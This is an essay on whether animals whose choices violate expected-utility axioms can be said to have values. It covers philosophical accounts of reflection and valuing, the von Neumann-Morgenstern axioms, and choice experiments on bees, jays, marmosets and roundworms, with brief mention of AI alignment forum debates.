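# Do animals that are not expected-utility maximisers have values?

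## What is being asked when someone asks whether an animal has values?

An animal has values if some things matter to it or guide its choices. People readily talk as though animals have values, saying that the dog loves the beach or the horse hates the trailer. But animals cannot tell anyone what they care about, and their choices are not always consistent enough for an observer to infer it.

If a cat walks past a full bowl and drinks only when someone turns on the tap, its owner might say that it values running water. Several different facts could make this true. The cat might choose the tap whenever it can have either. It might enjoy the tap more, or some process in its brain might rank the tap above the bowl before it moves. Or it might stand by its preference for running water if it could think about it. Some of these can be true without the others. A cat that learned to use the tap in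 a house where the bowl was always dirty may keep going there out of habit, with no extra pleasure, and an observer couldn't tell this just by counting its visits.

It is also unclear what the cat is supposed to value. The movement of the water, its coolness, or the company of the person who turns on the tap would each explain the cat's behaviour. An owner could test the last explanation by installing a fountain that runs all day. If the cat drinks from it when nobody is home, company doesn't explain the behaviour. But each such test only distinguishes between explanations that someone thought to compare.

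### Having values and being of value

"The cat has values" is a claim about the cat, while "the cat is valuable" is a claim about how others ought to treat it or what they would pay for it. A painting can be valuable without valuing anything, and someone could grant that a rat values warmth while denying that this gives anybody a reason to keep it warm. An essayist in The Point notes that many people find nothing odd in the sentence "I live alone with a cat", and takes this as a small sign that human beings can hardly see animals as what they are. The person who says it may know all of the cat's likes and dislikes, but the sentence doesn't count the cat as somebody to live with.

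The two claims are easy to confuse because arguments about both involve rationality. In *Animals and Rational Agency*, a chapter of his book on the moral status of animals, the philosopher Peter Carruthers asks whether any animals are rational agents. He asks because he is working within contractualism, the view that moral rules are those that rational agents would agree on. On that view, the answer bears on who has moral standing. He thinks an animal could in principle be a rational agent, as the talking rabbits of *Watership Down* would be if they existed. If every real animal failed his test, a contractualist of this kind would have to conclude that cats lack a certain moral standing, but that would leave open whether the cat values the tap.

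A further claim is that something is good *for* the animal. Dogs will eat chocolate, which poisons them, and cats fight the vaccination that protects them, so what an animal pursues is at least sometimes different from what is good for it. Desire theories of welfare narrow this gap by holding that a creature's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it wants, which makes it important to decide which wants count. *Desire theories of welfare and nonhuman animals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes revealed preferences, which show in behaviour, from reflective preferences, which a person would affirm after thinking. The two can differ when an activity is painful, because people tend to avoid activities that hurt even when those activities serve desires that they consider, on reflection, more important than avoiding the pain.

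The post adds that an injury can limit what someone does either through pain or by making the movement impossible. The same applies to animals. If the cat goes lame and stops jumping up to the sink, the jump may hurt too much, or the leg may no longer work. Neither would show that running water has stopped mattering to it. A doctor can ask a human patient about this, but with the cat we have only its behaviour, and any appeal to its reflective preferences needs some reason to think that it has them.

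### Two objections and a reply

Much of the recent argument about animal values comes from people interested in AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people actually want. A contributor to LessWrong, a forum where alignment is often discussed, once asked why researchers did not start with the values of monkeys, dolphins, dogs, fish or even amoebas. Human values seem fragile and vague, and may not even be well defined, and one would normally approach a problem like that by studying a simpler version first. The contributor supposed that values grow more complex with intelligence, and that less intelligent creatures would have their own version of them, but admitted that nobody knows from the inside what it is like to want things as a fish does.

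A contributor to the *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread* later suggested trying the same thing in practice. Researchers usually prepare for the hard case by aligning weak AI systems with human values, but they could instead try to align a weak system with the values of an animal, such as a cat. The contributor owns the tap-drinking cat and describes learning from scratch to read its body language, and so to tell when it wanted the tap, a game of fetch or a cuddle. The cat also seemed to lose concentration while drinking if anyone talked or was even in the room, and it would stop and look up. When the owner started leaving it alone, it finished sooner.

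The owner guessed what the cat wanted, acted on the guess and watched for a change, which is a reasonable informal test. But it works only if quick, undisturbed drinking is a sign that the cat is getting what it values, and that is the point in dispute. *Humor?*, a half-joking post about building an AI that looks after cats, concedes that the big problem is the lack of a good way to measure whether a higher intelligence is aligned with a lower one. It treats the domestication of cats as a kind of precedent, in which cats happened on a way to turn human brainpower towards their own well-being, and the arrangement lasted because it made them better at reproducing. Reproductive success can be measured, but it is a poor guide to what any individual cat wants, since a neutered cat cannot reproduce and still goes to the tap.

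The two standard objections to all this appear side by side in *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment*, a forum post which challenges anyone with an alignment method to apply it to a few bacteria. The poster expects some readers to protest that the cells are too simple to learn or reflect, and others to protest that they have no consistent values and merely execute a few hardcoded algorithms. Neither worry was new to philosophy, and neither is peculiar to bacteria. Put for animals in general, they come to this:

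- *The reflection objection.* A creature has values, as opposed to urges, only if it can step back from what it wants and ask whether to go on wanting it. That takes second-order desires, meaning desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a drink. Animals do not have them, so animals have only urges.
- *The coherence objection.* A creature has values only if its choices fit a single stable scale of better and worse, which is to say a single utility function. The choices of animals do not fit one, so there is no fact about what they value.

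The usual reply is that animals still have a version of values, and the main argument for this is a comparison with people. Humans do not have consistent values either, as the E. coli post points out, and human reflection also fails once it requires enough computation. If these limitations ruled out having values, no creature would have them, including humans.

This rebuttal works against anyone who demands perfect consistency or unlimited reflection, but it does not show that animals have values. One commenter under the post denied that a person's case is at all like a bacterium's. A person offered a menu of slightly wiser versions of himself can try to say which one best captures what he really cares about, and the version he picks can do the same. This process may go wrong somewhere, but a bacterium cannot even start it. Another participant granted the difference but doubted that it helps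 much, since someone who has no tools for thinking about a single cell's values presumably has none for telling whether the chain of ever wiser selves leads to anything worth calling human values. That seems a fair point about the state of the theory, but it concerns what theorists can establish and gives no new reason to think a bacterium has values.

Another comment poses a problem for the coherence objection in particular. The commenter thought that bacteria probably have no values to begin with, so inconsistency is not the issue, and that mice would have been a better example. The same reasoning applies to any animal. Something with no preferences, such as a stone, cannot have inconsistent ones. An observer who finds an animal's choices inconsistent must already be treating them as choices made for the sake of something. The objector then has to explain how the animal can want incompatible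 things while valuing nothing.

The phrase "a version of values" is ambiguous. It might mean that a monkey values things in the same way a person does, but values fewer and simpler things. It might also mean that something in the monkey plays part of the role that values play in a person, and that people stretch the word to cover it. The hope of practising on monkeys before moving on to humans depends on the first reading, or something close to it. On the second, a researcher could learn everything about monkeys and find that the lessons do not transfer to humans.

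### Preference, utility and the four axioms

The coherence objection relies on a standard from decision theory that is more exact than the everyday idea of consistency. A preference ranks one option over another, and observers usually infer it from choice. If the cat can reach both the tap and the bowl and goes to the tap, they infer that it prefers the tap. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If the cat prefers the tap to the bowl and the bowl to a puddle, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1, because so far only the order matters.

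When a choice involves risk, the order in which the cat ranks the three drinks no longer settles what it should do. Suppose it can drink from the bowl now or wait by a tap that somebody may or may not turn on, with only the puddle left if nobody comes. What it should do now also depends on how much better the tap is than the bowl, compared with how much better the bowl is than the puddle. The standard way to evaluate a gamble is to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives the gamble's expected utility. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, whether or not it does any calculation.

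In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences fit this description. They are the preferences that satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

1. *Completeness.* Given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. It never simply lacks a view.
2. *Transitivity.* If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers A to C.
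3. *Continuity.* If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then there are some odds at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B for certain. This excludes, for instance, an outcome so dreadful that the agent would give up any gain to avoid the tiniest chance of it.
4. *Independence.* Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

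If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function on which it prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Conversely, any agent that ranks gambles by expected utility satisfies the axioms. The preferences determine the utility function except for the choice of a zero and a unit, which can vary just as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. So a utility of 1 for a cat can't be compared with a utility of 1 for a bird without some further basis for the comparison.

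The theorem lets an observer describe the agent *as if* it were maximising expected utility, however the agent actually makes its choices. A cat could satisfy the axioms through reflexes or through deliberation, so we should not expect to find a table of utilities inside it. The utilities summarise choices between gambles. They are not amounts of pleasure, and an agent that feels nothing could have them. A toy car that steered towards whichever option would give it the most light on average would satisfy all four axioms, but few people would say that light matters to it.

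So fitting a utility function does not seem to be enough for having values in the sense of things mattering, whether or not it is necessary. The toy car also shows that executing a hardcoded algorithm is different from being inconsistent, though the complaint about bacteria treats them as one defect. A simple algorithm can be perfectly consistent, and may be so more easily than a complex one.

### A jay and some raisins

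Imagine a jay whose utilities are 0 for no raisins, 0.6 for two raisins and 1 for five. The 0 and the 1 are conventions, but the 0.6 means that the jay is indifferent between getting two raisins for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of five and a 40% chance of none.

An experimenter offers the jay two raisins for certain or a 50% chance of five. Two raisins have a utility of 0.6 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the jay should take the two raisins. Next the experimenter offers a 20% chance of two raisins or a 10% chance of five. The expected utilities are 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, so the jay should again choose the chance of two.

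The two choices should agree because the later pair of options is the earlier pair with an 80% chance of getting nothing mixed into each side, which reduces certainty to 20% and a 50% chance to 10%. By the independence axiom, adding the same chance of nothing to both sides cannot reverse the preference. Suppose the jay takes two raisins for certain but then prefers the 10% chance of five to the 20% chance of two. If getting no raisins has a utility of 0, the first choice requires two raisins to be worth more than half of what five are worth, and the second requires them to be worth less than half. No assignment of utilities can meet both requirements, so this jay has violated the independence axiom.

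A jay can be cautious without violating the axioms. The gambles on five raisins yield more raisins on average in both cases (2.5 against 2, and 0.5 against 0.4), so a jay that takes the smaller prize each time gives up some food on average for a better chance of getting any. The axioms also allow a bolder jay to gamble on five raisins each time, but they rule out taking the smaller prize in one case and gambling on five raisins in the other.

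The theorem takes the probabilities as given, but a jay can't be told the odds and has to learn them over many trials. Suppose it never learns to distinguish a 10% chance from a 20% chance and treats both as about 15%. With the same utilities as before, two raisins now have an expected utility of 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 and five have 0.15 × 1 = 0.15, so the jay chooses the five. An experimenter would record a reversal, even though the jay's ranking of outcomes would be consistent and its mistake would be about the odds.

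But suppose the reversal is genuine and the jay knows the odds. Then no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function describes its choices. The jay may still choose five raisins over two, and two over none, every time the prizes are certain. To conclude from its choices between gambles that the jay values nothing, the objector must also assume that having values consists in having a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, and the theorem does not establish that.

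## Must a creature be able to reflect on its wants in order to have values?

A jay's preferences could satisfy all four axioms even if the jay could not reflect on them, because the axioms concern only how the preferences fit together. Satisfying them therefore doesn't answer the objection that values require reflection. People who raise this objection are usually thinking of someone who badly wants a cigarette but thinks it worthless, or who wants to stay in bed and despises herself for it. She has a view about her wants, and her values may seem to lie in that view.

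The case for requiring reflection rests mainly on papers by Harry Frankfurt, David Lewis and Gary Watson. These philosophers disagree about what exactly the requirement is, and therefore about what a dog lacks.

### Desires about desires

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about first-order desires. A dog that wants to chase a squirrel has a first-order desire. A doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire if he wants to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients, and he might want this without wanting the craving to make him take it. But someone who wants to want to concentrate on his work usually wants that desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he thinks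 that only creatures with second-order volitions are persons. He calls a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton, and he includes all very young children and all non-human animals that have desires in this group.

Frankfurt illustrates the difference with two drug addicts. Both want the drug and always give in, though both may also want to refrain. The unwilling addict sides with his desire to refrain and feels defeated when he gives in. The wanton addict takes no side and simply acts on whichever desire is stronger.

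Suppose a dog wants to chase a squirrel across the road but also wants to stay with its owner, who has just called. On Frankfurt's account, the stronger desire moves the dog, and the dog does not care which one that is. Frankfurt calls such a creature a wanton. A wanton can reason about how to get what it wants, so a dog that works out where the fence has a gap is still a wanton. To stop being one, it would have to want a particular desire to move it, such as the desire to come when called.

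Frankfurt concludes that a wanton has no stake in the conflict between its desires, but this is true only in a narrow sense. The dog has no stake in which desire wins, but it may have a large stake in the squirrel. Frankfurt grants that a wanton with conflicting desires will not be fully satisfied whichever one wins. His paper, which is about persons and free will, does not claim that nothing matters to wantons. To conclude that the dog has only urges because it is a wanton, the objector must also assume that a creature values only what it wants to want.

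In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which are roughly those in which a person imagines the thing as fully as possible. He takes valuing a thing to be desiring to desire it. On this view, an addict who craves his high but wishes he didn't crave it does not value it. He may value sobriety even when he doesn't desire it, because he wants to desire it.

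On this view, a dog values its walk only if it wants to want the walk. Presumably it has no such wish, so it values nothing. Imagining the walk more vividly would make it want the walk more, but wouldn't give it a desire about that desire. We could idealise the dog further, until it had desires about its desires, but then we would learn its extrapolated volition (what it would want if it knew more and reasoned better), not what it values now.

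Lewis's formula also gives the wrong result for some people. Frankfurt's doctor desires to desire the drug, so the formula, read literally, implies that he values the drug. But he wants that desire only because he values understanding his patients. The natural repair is to count only desires that someone wants to have for their own sake. This fixes the doctor's case, but the dog still counts as having no values because it has no desires about its own desires.

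### Wanting something and thinking it good

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, distinguishes valuing from desiring in a different way. On his view, to value something is to think it good or worthwhile, and a person can desire something without valuing it. He supports this with the cases of a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither of them sees anything in favour of the act, not even something that other considerations outweigh.

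Watson gives two accounts of what having values involves. In the first, an agent's values are the principles and ends that he would say, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. In the second, an agent has a valuational system, a set of considerations that combine with his factual beliefs to yield judgements about what to do, all things considered. He also has a motivational system, the considerations that move him to act. In people the two systems overlap but can differ. In animals, Watson writes, motivation has a single source in appetite and perhaps passion, and there is no valuational system, "or so we normally think".

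The first account excludes the dog, since a dog articulates nothing. But it may also exclude a man who has lost all language after a stroke, and Watson admits that articulate conceptions of the good are something of a fiction even for most people. The second account is a fairer test. To pass it, the dog at the roadside would have to judge that going back to its owner is the thing to do, and this judgment would have to be more than wanting to go back.

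It is hard to see how an observer could tell whether a creature values something or merely wants it. Valuing something involves wanting it, and wanting it involves being disposed to try to get it, so Watson does not expect to find a clear difference in behaviour. A utility function fitted to a person's choices would have the same problem. If the squash player hit his opponent, an observer would record a preference for hitting him, whether or not he valued doing so.

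Not every restraint on appetite counts as a value. Watson describes a man whose upbringing left him averse to divorce, even though he sees no justification for staying married. Watson treats this aversion like an appetite because it doesn't depend on the man's judgement. A dog that still slinks off the sofa years after people stopped objecting may have a similar aversion. Its obedience is therefore poor evidence of a valuational system, even though the dog gives up something it wants.

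### What ranks the second-order desires?

Watson also objects to Frankfurt that a second-order volition is itself a desire, so adding higher-order desires only increases, as he puts it, the number of contenders. An addict who wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to win has three desires, and Watson asks why the third should represent what the addict himself wants. The addict could be a wanton about that desire, and not care whether it prevails. If he needs a third-order desire to back it up, the same question arises about that one, and so on.

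Frankfurt anticipated this objection. He replies that a person can end the series of higher-order desires without being arbitrary, by identifying decisively with one of his first-order desires. For example, a man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work can say that there is no further question about whether he wants to want that.

Watson thinks that this either leaves the question unanswered or concedes the point. If commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to courses of action. Someone deciding how to spend the evening normally asks what is most worth doing, not which of her desires she would like to be effective. Once she has decided that visiting her father is most worth doing, she may well want her desire to visit him to prevail, but that second-order volition comes from her judgement about the visit.

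This seems right, and it has a consequence for animals that Watson does not draw. If evaluation is directed at courses of action, a creature can have values without reflecting on its wants. On Watson's view the dog lacks a judgement about the squirrel, but to have values it would not also need a judgement about wanting the squirrel.

Another puzzle is where second-order desires come from. *Explaining Higher-Order Desires* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, considers the suggestion that they are instrumental: a heroin addict wants to lose his craving because that would be good for his health. If the craving has a strength of 10 and the desire for health a strength of 6, the desire for health gives him a reason of strength 6 to get rid of the craving. But the craving gives him a reason of strength 10 to get rid of his concern for health, which interferes with taking heroin. His second-order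 desires would then have the same ranking as his first-order ones, and he ought to wish that he cared less about his health. Adding his concern for his family and savings doesn't change this, because if everything on the side of health added up to more than 10, it would already outweigh the craving and he wouldn't take the drug.

An unwilling addict must have some basis for rejecting his craving other than the strengths of his first-order desires. Watson can say that this basis is the addict's judgement of what is good. Lewis did not want to explain valuing as a belief that something is valuable, so he cannot easily give the same answer. He could say that people just have some second-order desires, perhaps because of how they grew up. But the addict just has his craving too, so it is unclear why his second-order desires have more authority.

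Watson's account also needs a stopping point. In his view, a person can criticise some of her values from the standpoint of others, but she can't step outside all of them at once without ceasing to have a point of view. That seems a reasonable place to stop, but a dog can't step outside its appetites either, and they might equally be called its point of view. Watson would reply that they are only appetites. His argument that a dog has no values therefore depends on a sharp difference between an appetite and a judgement that something is good.

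### Infants and people with dementia

A one-year-old screams when his mother leaves the room and calms down when she comes back. He has no second-order volitions, doesn't desire to desire his mother, and has no conception of a defensible life, so on all three accounts he doesn't value her.

One could accept that babies want things and that valuing comes later, which isn't an absurd view. A child, unlike a puppy, will learn to reflect, but the fact that he will do so later doesn't make his mother matter to him any more now.

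In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues against the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that people with serious dementia can no longer have convictions about what makes a life good because they have lost their grasp of their lives as a whole. One of her cases is Dr B, a retired academic with Alzheimer's disease who did badly on tests of memory and orientation. He became absorbed in a psychologist's research project in which he was a participant, and he considered it far more serious than the daily activities at his care centre. Jaworska argues that he valued the project rather than merely enjoying it, and that it was tied to his sense of his own worth. In her view, a person who values something also thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, whereas someone who wants an ice cream needn't mind if the want goes away. Dr B could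 value the project in this way without grasping his life as a whole.

This is a weaker requirement, but dogs probably still don't meet it, since they give no sign of wondering whether it would be a mistake to stop wanting something. Dr B had also spent decades reflecting before he fell ill. His case shows that values can outlast some of the abilities that helped to form them, but it leaves open whether they could have arisen without those abilities.

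Small children are a better test of that, and Jaworska turns to them in later work. *Caring and Internality* (2007) describes caring as a pattern of emotions and desires that centres on one object and lasts over time. Someone who cares about a friend is glad when the friend does well, afraid when she is in danger, relieved when the danger passes and sad when she is gone. A child can have these emotions without thinking about his own attitudes, and Jaworska thinks young children do care in this way.

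Whether dogs have values is partly an empirical question. A dog that searches the house for a missing companion, and makes a great fuss when the companion returns, shows some of the behaviour we would expect if it valued that companion. But its distress would also have to depend on how the companion fares, and not just on the dog's own comfort. If the dog settled as soon as anyone sat down with it, it may only have missed having company.

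### Does reflection create values or revise them?

According to *The Primacy of the Passions*, value consists in the order and structure that reflection and deliberation impose on desire. On this view, the dog's desires don't amount to values because they lack that structure. The alternative is that reflection rearranges, corrects or drops things that already matter to someone.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to keep up the piano. She considers how much she enjoys playing, how dull the practice is, and how much her mother likes to hear her. Each of these seems to count for something before she starts thinking about it. If they counted only because she had reflected on them earlier, that reflection would have needed its own considerations, which would start another regress. So something must matter to her without her having reflected on it. Watson similarly observes that people value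 meals partly because they get hungry, and that someone who lived on tasteless capsules and never felt hunger would be missing something worthwhile. Appetite has to provide the pleasure of a good dinner before a person can endorse it.

A defender of the first view can reply that enjoyment and boredom are only raw material for reflection, and that only the result should be called "values". The regress doesn't refute this, because the defender never said that the raw material counted as values. But the disagreement is then less deep than it looked, because the dog would still have things that matter to it, which give reflection its point, and would lack only the organised result.

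Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, puts great weight on reflection but thinks that things can matter to creatures without it. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she holds that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a good reason to act, and that other animals cannot. But an animal still experiences its own condition and perceives the world as full of things to seek and avoid, so it feels and pursues its own good. Oil, by contrast, is good for a car only in the sense that the car runs better with it. Being caught by a fox is bad for a rabbit in a way that matters to the rabbit, even though it can't ask whether escaping is a worthy aim.

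Korsgaard allows that a creature's sense of its own good can mislead it, as when a dog eats chocolate. Her argument supports the claim that animals have values in the sense at issue here, which is that things matter to them. It doesn't show that they make the kind of judgements Watson had in mind.

### Feelings as judgements

One writer on animal welfare argues that many of them do. He separates four things that can make up an individual's subjective welfare, and a dog at the door of the vet's surgery can illustrate all four:

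- *Hedonic states* are pleasant or unpleasant experiences. The dog feels awful.
- *Felt desires* are experiences of being drawn to something or repelled by it. The dog feels a pull towards the car.
- *Belief-like preferences* are judgements that something is good, bad, better or worse. The dog takes the surgery to be a bad place.
- *Choice-based preferences* lie in what an individual chooses or would choose. The dog heads for the car when the lead goes slack.

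Watson's requirement concerns the third, and the writer argues that an animal with either of the first two may already meet it. Believing that something is bad plausibly means representing it in a negative light, being motivated to avoid or stop it, and acting as if it were bad. An animal with a conscious aversion does all of this, and it needs no words to do so. Some people report having no inner speech and hardly any mental imagery, and we don't conclude that they cannot make judgements.

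It also doesn't seem to require a concept of judgement. In *Thoughtless Brutes* (1973), the philosopher Norman Malcolm describes a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and runs up a maple instead, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. We naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak, without supposing that it has a concept of belief. If it can believe this without that concept, perhaps it can also take the surgery to be bad without a concept of value.

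There is some evidence that animals can also classify their own bad feelings. In *Evaluation of Animal Welfare by the Self-Expression of an Anxiety State* (1995), Carey and Fry used a drug to make pigs anxious. To get food, a pig had to press one lever repeatedly when anxious and alternate between two levers when not. The pigs then applied the rule to anxiety with other causes, so they could pick out something common to different frightening situations. It would be more impressive if they also grouped pain, disgust and hunger with anxiety, but I could find no study that had tested this.

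The main difficulty with treating feelings as judgements of value is that they can conflict with a person's other judgements. A patient may be terrified of an injection that he judges to be good for him. If his terror is a judgement that the injection is bad, he believes that it is both good and bad. The writer suggests several possible answers. The two judgements might concern different aspects of the injection, or come from separate mental systems. People might simply hold inconsistent beliefs. Or feelings might be appearances of value, and people might form beliefs by weighing these appearances against each other.

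Watson could accept the last suggestion. A stick half under water looks bent even to people who know it is straight, and no one says they believe it is bent. Similarly, the injection seems bad to the patient, but he doesn't judge it to be bad. The dog at the vet's, however, has no means of overruling the appearance. When an animal can't correct how things look to it, we are usually willing to say it believes they are that way, as with the cat in the oak. It's not obvious why we should be stricter about how good or bad things seem to it.

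The writer puts the chance that conscious feelings are enough for belief-like preferences at 30 to 80 per cent, and the chance that mammals generally have such feelings at 80 to 95 per cent. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives a 24 to 76 per cent chance that mammals have belief-like preferences. He raises this to 40 to 90 per cent because mammals may also meet somewhat stricter definitions, and gives birds 30 to 80 per cent. These are guesses, but most of the spread comes from doubt about what a judgement is, so learning more about mammals would do little to narrow it.

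He is less sure that animals have choice-based preferences, even though choices are what experimenters find easiest to record. He worries that counting every response as a choice would include reflexes, so he considers only choices under voluntary control that involve conscious reasons, intentions or plans. Many animals make such choices if acting on a conscious feeling is enough, but the evidence is much weaker if a conscious plan is necessary. Apes and crows seem to plan ahead. A rat's brain can run through a route before the rat takes it, but this may happen unconsciously. He also doubts that choice-based preferences matter much in themselves, since an individual can choose something without being attracted to it.

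Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, report that many scholars think valuing something involves having various dispositions. This view supports the claim that the dog has values, since it is disposed to tremble at the surgery, to pull away from it, and to cheer up when the car drives past. But it doesn't settle the question, because valuing might also require dispositions to endorse or defend a want.

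### Can a desire belong to an animal that cannot endorse it?

An unwilling addict can say that his craving isn't really his, because he rejects it. If a desire is someone's own only when they endorse it, then an animal that can't reflect on its desires has none of its own, and replacing one with another should not in itself harm the animal.

Wilcox (2022), in *The Harm of Desire Modification in Non-Human Animals*, accepts that animals can't endorse their desires but rejects the conclusion. He imagines someone drugging a dog, or operating on its brain, so that it wants a walk only once a week, and someone giving a mother monkey an electric shock whenever she goes near her infant, until she no longer wants to touch it. Both cases are objectionable partly because the dog will lose fitness and the monkey suffers pain. To set these reasons aside, Wilcox considers a wild animal that undergoes a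 painless operation in its sleep and ends up with different desires but no less satisfaction. He thinks this animal has also been harmed, even though it will never know.

Wilcox thinks the harm lies in how the desire came about, not in its being unnatural for the species. Individual animals have unusual desires of their own, like the wild polar bear that regularly played with a sled dog. Normally an animal has sensations, forms beliefs about how pleasant they are, and comes to want things as a result. It has some control over this because it chooses where to go and can stop what it is doing, as when it spits out a sour fruit and looks elsewhere. Brain surgery bypasses this process, while forced conditioning leaves it in place but removes the chance to withdraw. In both cases, Wilcox argues, the animal has less control over what it comes to want, and the new desire is less its own. Teaching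 a dog to walk calmly by offering it biscuits is different because the dog can refuse them.

Wilcox's test gives a sense in which one desire can be more an animal's own than another, without requiring second-order desires, but it isn't clear that this is the right sense. When a ewe gives birth, hormonal changes that have little to do with her choices make her want to nurse a lamb, although she may have ignored lambs the week before. By Wilcox's test, her attachment to the lamb should be less her own than her taste for a particular corner of the field, which seems backwards. He could reply that only interference by another agent makes a desire less the animal's own. But then the test would depend on what somebody did to the animal, and we could no longer use it to work out which of her desires are most her own.

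Wilcox's argument also depends on the intuition about the sleeping animal, and on the assumption that directing its own life is good for an animal even when this doesn't change how its life feels. Someone who thinks only experiences matter will accept neither. The monkey is a more convincing case because she loses something that mattered to her, but that would count as a loss even on the view he rejects.

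### Rats that decline a test

So far the argument has assumed that animals cannot reflect. Some do monitor their own minds to a degree, an ability psychologists call metacognition. Several species look for more information when a task is hard, or opt out of it when they can.

In *Metacognition in the Rat* (2007), Foote and Crystal played rats a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds, which the rats had to classify as short or long. A correct answer earned six food pellets and a wrong one earned nothing. On some trials, the rat could decline the test and receive three pellets for certain. The rats declined most often when the noise was of middling length and therefore hard to classify. They also did worst on these noises when they could not decline. Foote and Crystal concluded that rats can tell when they don't know the answer.

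A rat that guessed at random would be right half the time and earn 0.5 × 6 = 3 pellets on average, the same as it got for declining. If it could do any better than chance, it lost food by declining, so the rats that declined may have disliked the risk. A simpler explanation of the whole pattern is that they had learned to choose the safe option when they heard a middling noise, much as they might learn to choose it when they saw a light. Smith, Beran, Couchman and colleagues (2008), in *The Comparative Study of Metacognition*, used formal models to show that rewarding an animal for declining leaves the results open to explanations of this sort. Later experiments have made purely associative explanations less plausible for some species, but an animal could still respond to its own uncertainty without representing it as a state of mind.

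Suppose the generous interpretation is correct, and the rat knows that it is unsure whether the noise was long or short. It responds in a way that still gets it some pellets, but nothing in the experiment gives it a reason to consider whether pellets are worth having. It could still be what Frankfurt calls a wanton, since he allows that a wanton can deliberate skilfully about means. The pigs come a little closer to reflecting on their wants, because anxiety is a bad state to be in and they could recognise it. But they recognised it in order to press the right lever, and the experiment could not show whether a pig would rather be less easily frightened.

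## Do animals choose as expected-utility maximisers would?

The coherence objection depends on the claim that animals' choices do not fit a single utility function. Reflection is hard to observe from outside, but experimenters can test this claim. For several decades they have offered bees, birds, rodents, monkeys and worms a choice of rewards and looked for patterns that violate one of the axioms of expected utility theory.

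Animals seldom choose the same way every time, so a single inconsistent choice is weak evidence about their preferences. Experimenters usually count an animal as preferring A to B if it chooses A more than half the time. Transitivity then has three versions of increasing strength. Suppose a jay takes A over B on 60% of trials and B over C on 70%. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to take A over C more than half the time, moderate stochastic transitivity at least 60% of the time, and strong stochastic transitivity at least 70%. Preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, only if weak stochastic transitivity fails.

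Choice experiments can hardly test completeness. An animal offered two options will usually choose one whether or not it has a preference, and an even split of choices could mean that it is indifferent, wavers, or has no ranking at all. The experiments therefore focus on transitivity, the effect of adding options, and independence.

### Preferences that run in a circle

In 1994 Sharoni Shafir published a test of transitivity in honeybees. The bees chose between artificial flowers that differed in depth and in the amount of nectar, so a bee might have to reach further to get more nectar. Most of the bees were stochastically transitive, but some were not, according to the summary in Yamada (2017), *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*.

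Thomas Waite (2001) found intransitive preferences in gray jays, which hoard food. He put one raisin a short way inside a tube, two raisins further in and three further still. The jays preferred the one raisin to the two and the two to the three, but did not prefer the one to the three. They may have compared the options feature by feature instead of scoring each one separately. A jay might not go slightly further into the tube for one extra raisin, but go further still for two.

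Yamada's own subjects were six marmosets, which are small South American monkeys. Each monkey chose between every pair of five foods, including banana, sweet potato and steamed cake. It made two choices per pair in each of three conditions (sated, moderately fed and hungry), or 60 choices in all. For every set of three foods, Yamada counted how many of the possible combinations of choices formed a cycle. The average was 15.8% when the monkeys were sated, 15.4% when moderately fed and 5.4% when hungry. An earlier study using a similar measure found about 4% in people.

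A monkey choosing at random would produce cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are circular. The sated marmosets were not very far from that rate. This doesn't show that they had circular preferences, because two choices per pair are too few to distinguish a fixed cycle from wavering. In 43% of pairs the sated monkeys chose each food once, and a split like that can complete a cycle even if the monkey likes the two foods about equally. Hunger did not detectably change how often each monkey chose each food, so the hungry monkeys seem to have had much the same tastes and to have followed them more reliably.

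A far larger data set comes from *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons*, put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, with attractive chemicals near the edge, and counted where they ended up. They tested 28 options (various doses of seven chemicals, plus a plain buffer) in all 378 pairings. In more than 85% of pairings, the worms preferred the option that attracted them more strongly on its own. Among the 243 sets of three different chemicals that the experimenters could classify with confidence, only 3% formed a full cycle.

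The researchers then adjusted the doses until the worms' preferences reliably formed a cycle. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. This pattern held on average over 14 days of experiments, so it wasn't due to a few unusual worms.

A group's majority preferences can be circular even when no member's are. If one worm ranks three odours A, B, C, another B, C, A and another C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Iwanir and colleagues checked for this by collecting the minority of worms that had gone to trimethylthiazole instead of diacetyl and testing them again. Worms with settled rankings should have made the same choice again, but most went to diacetyl.

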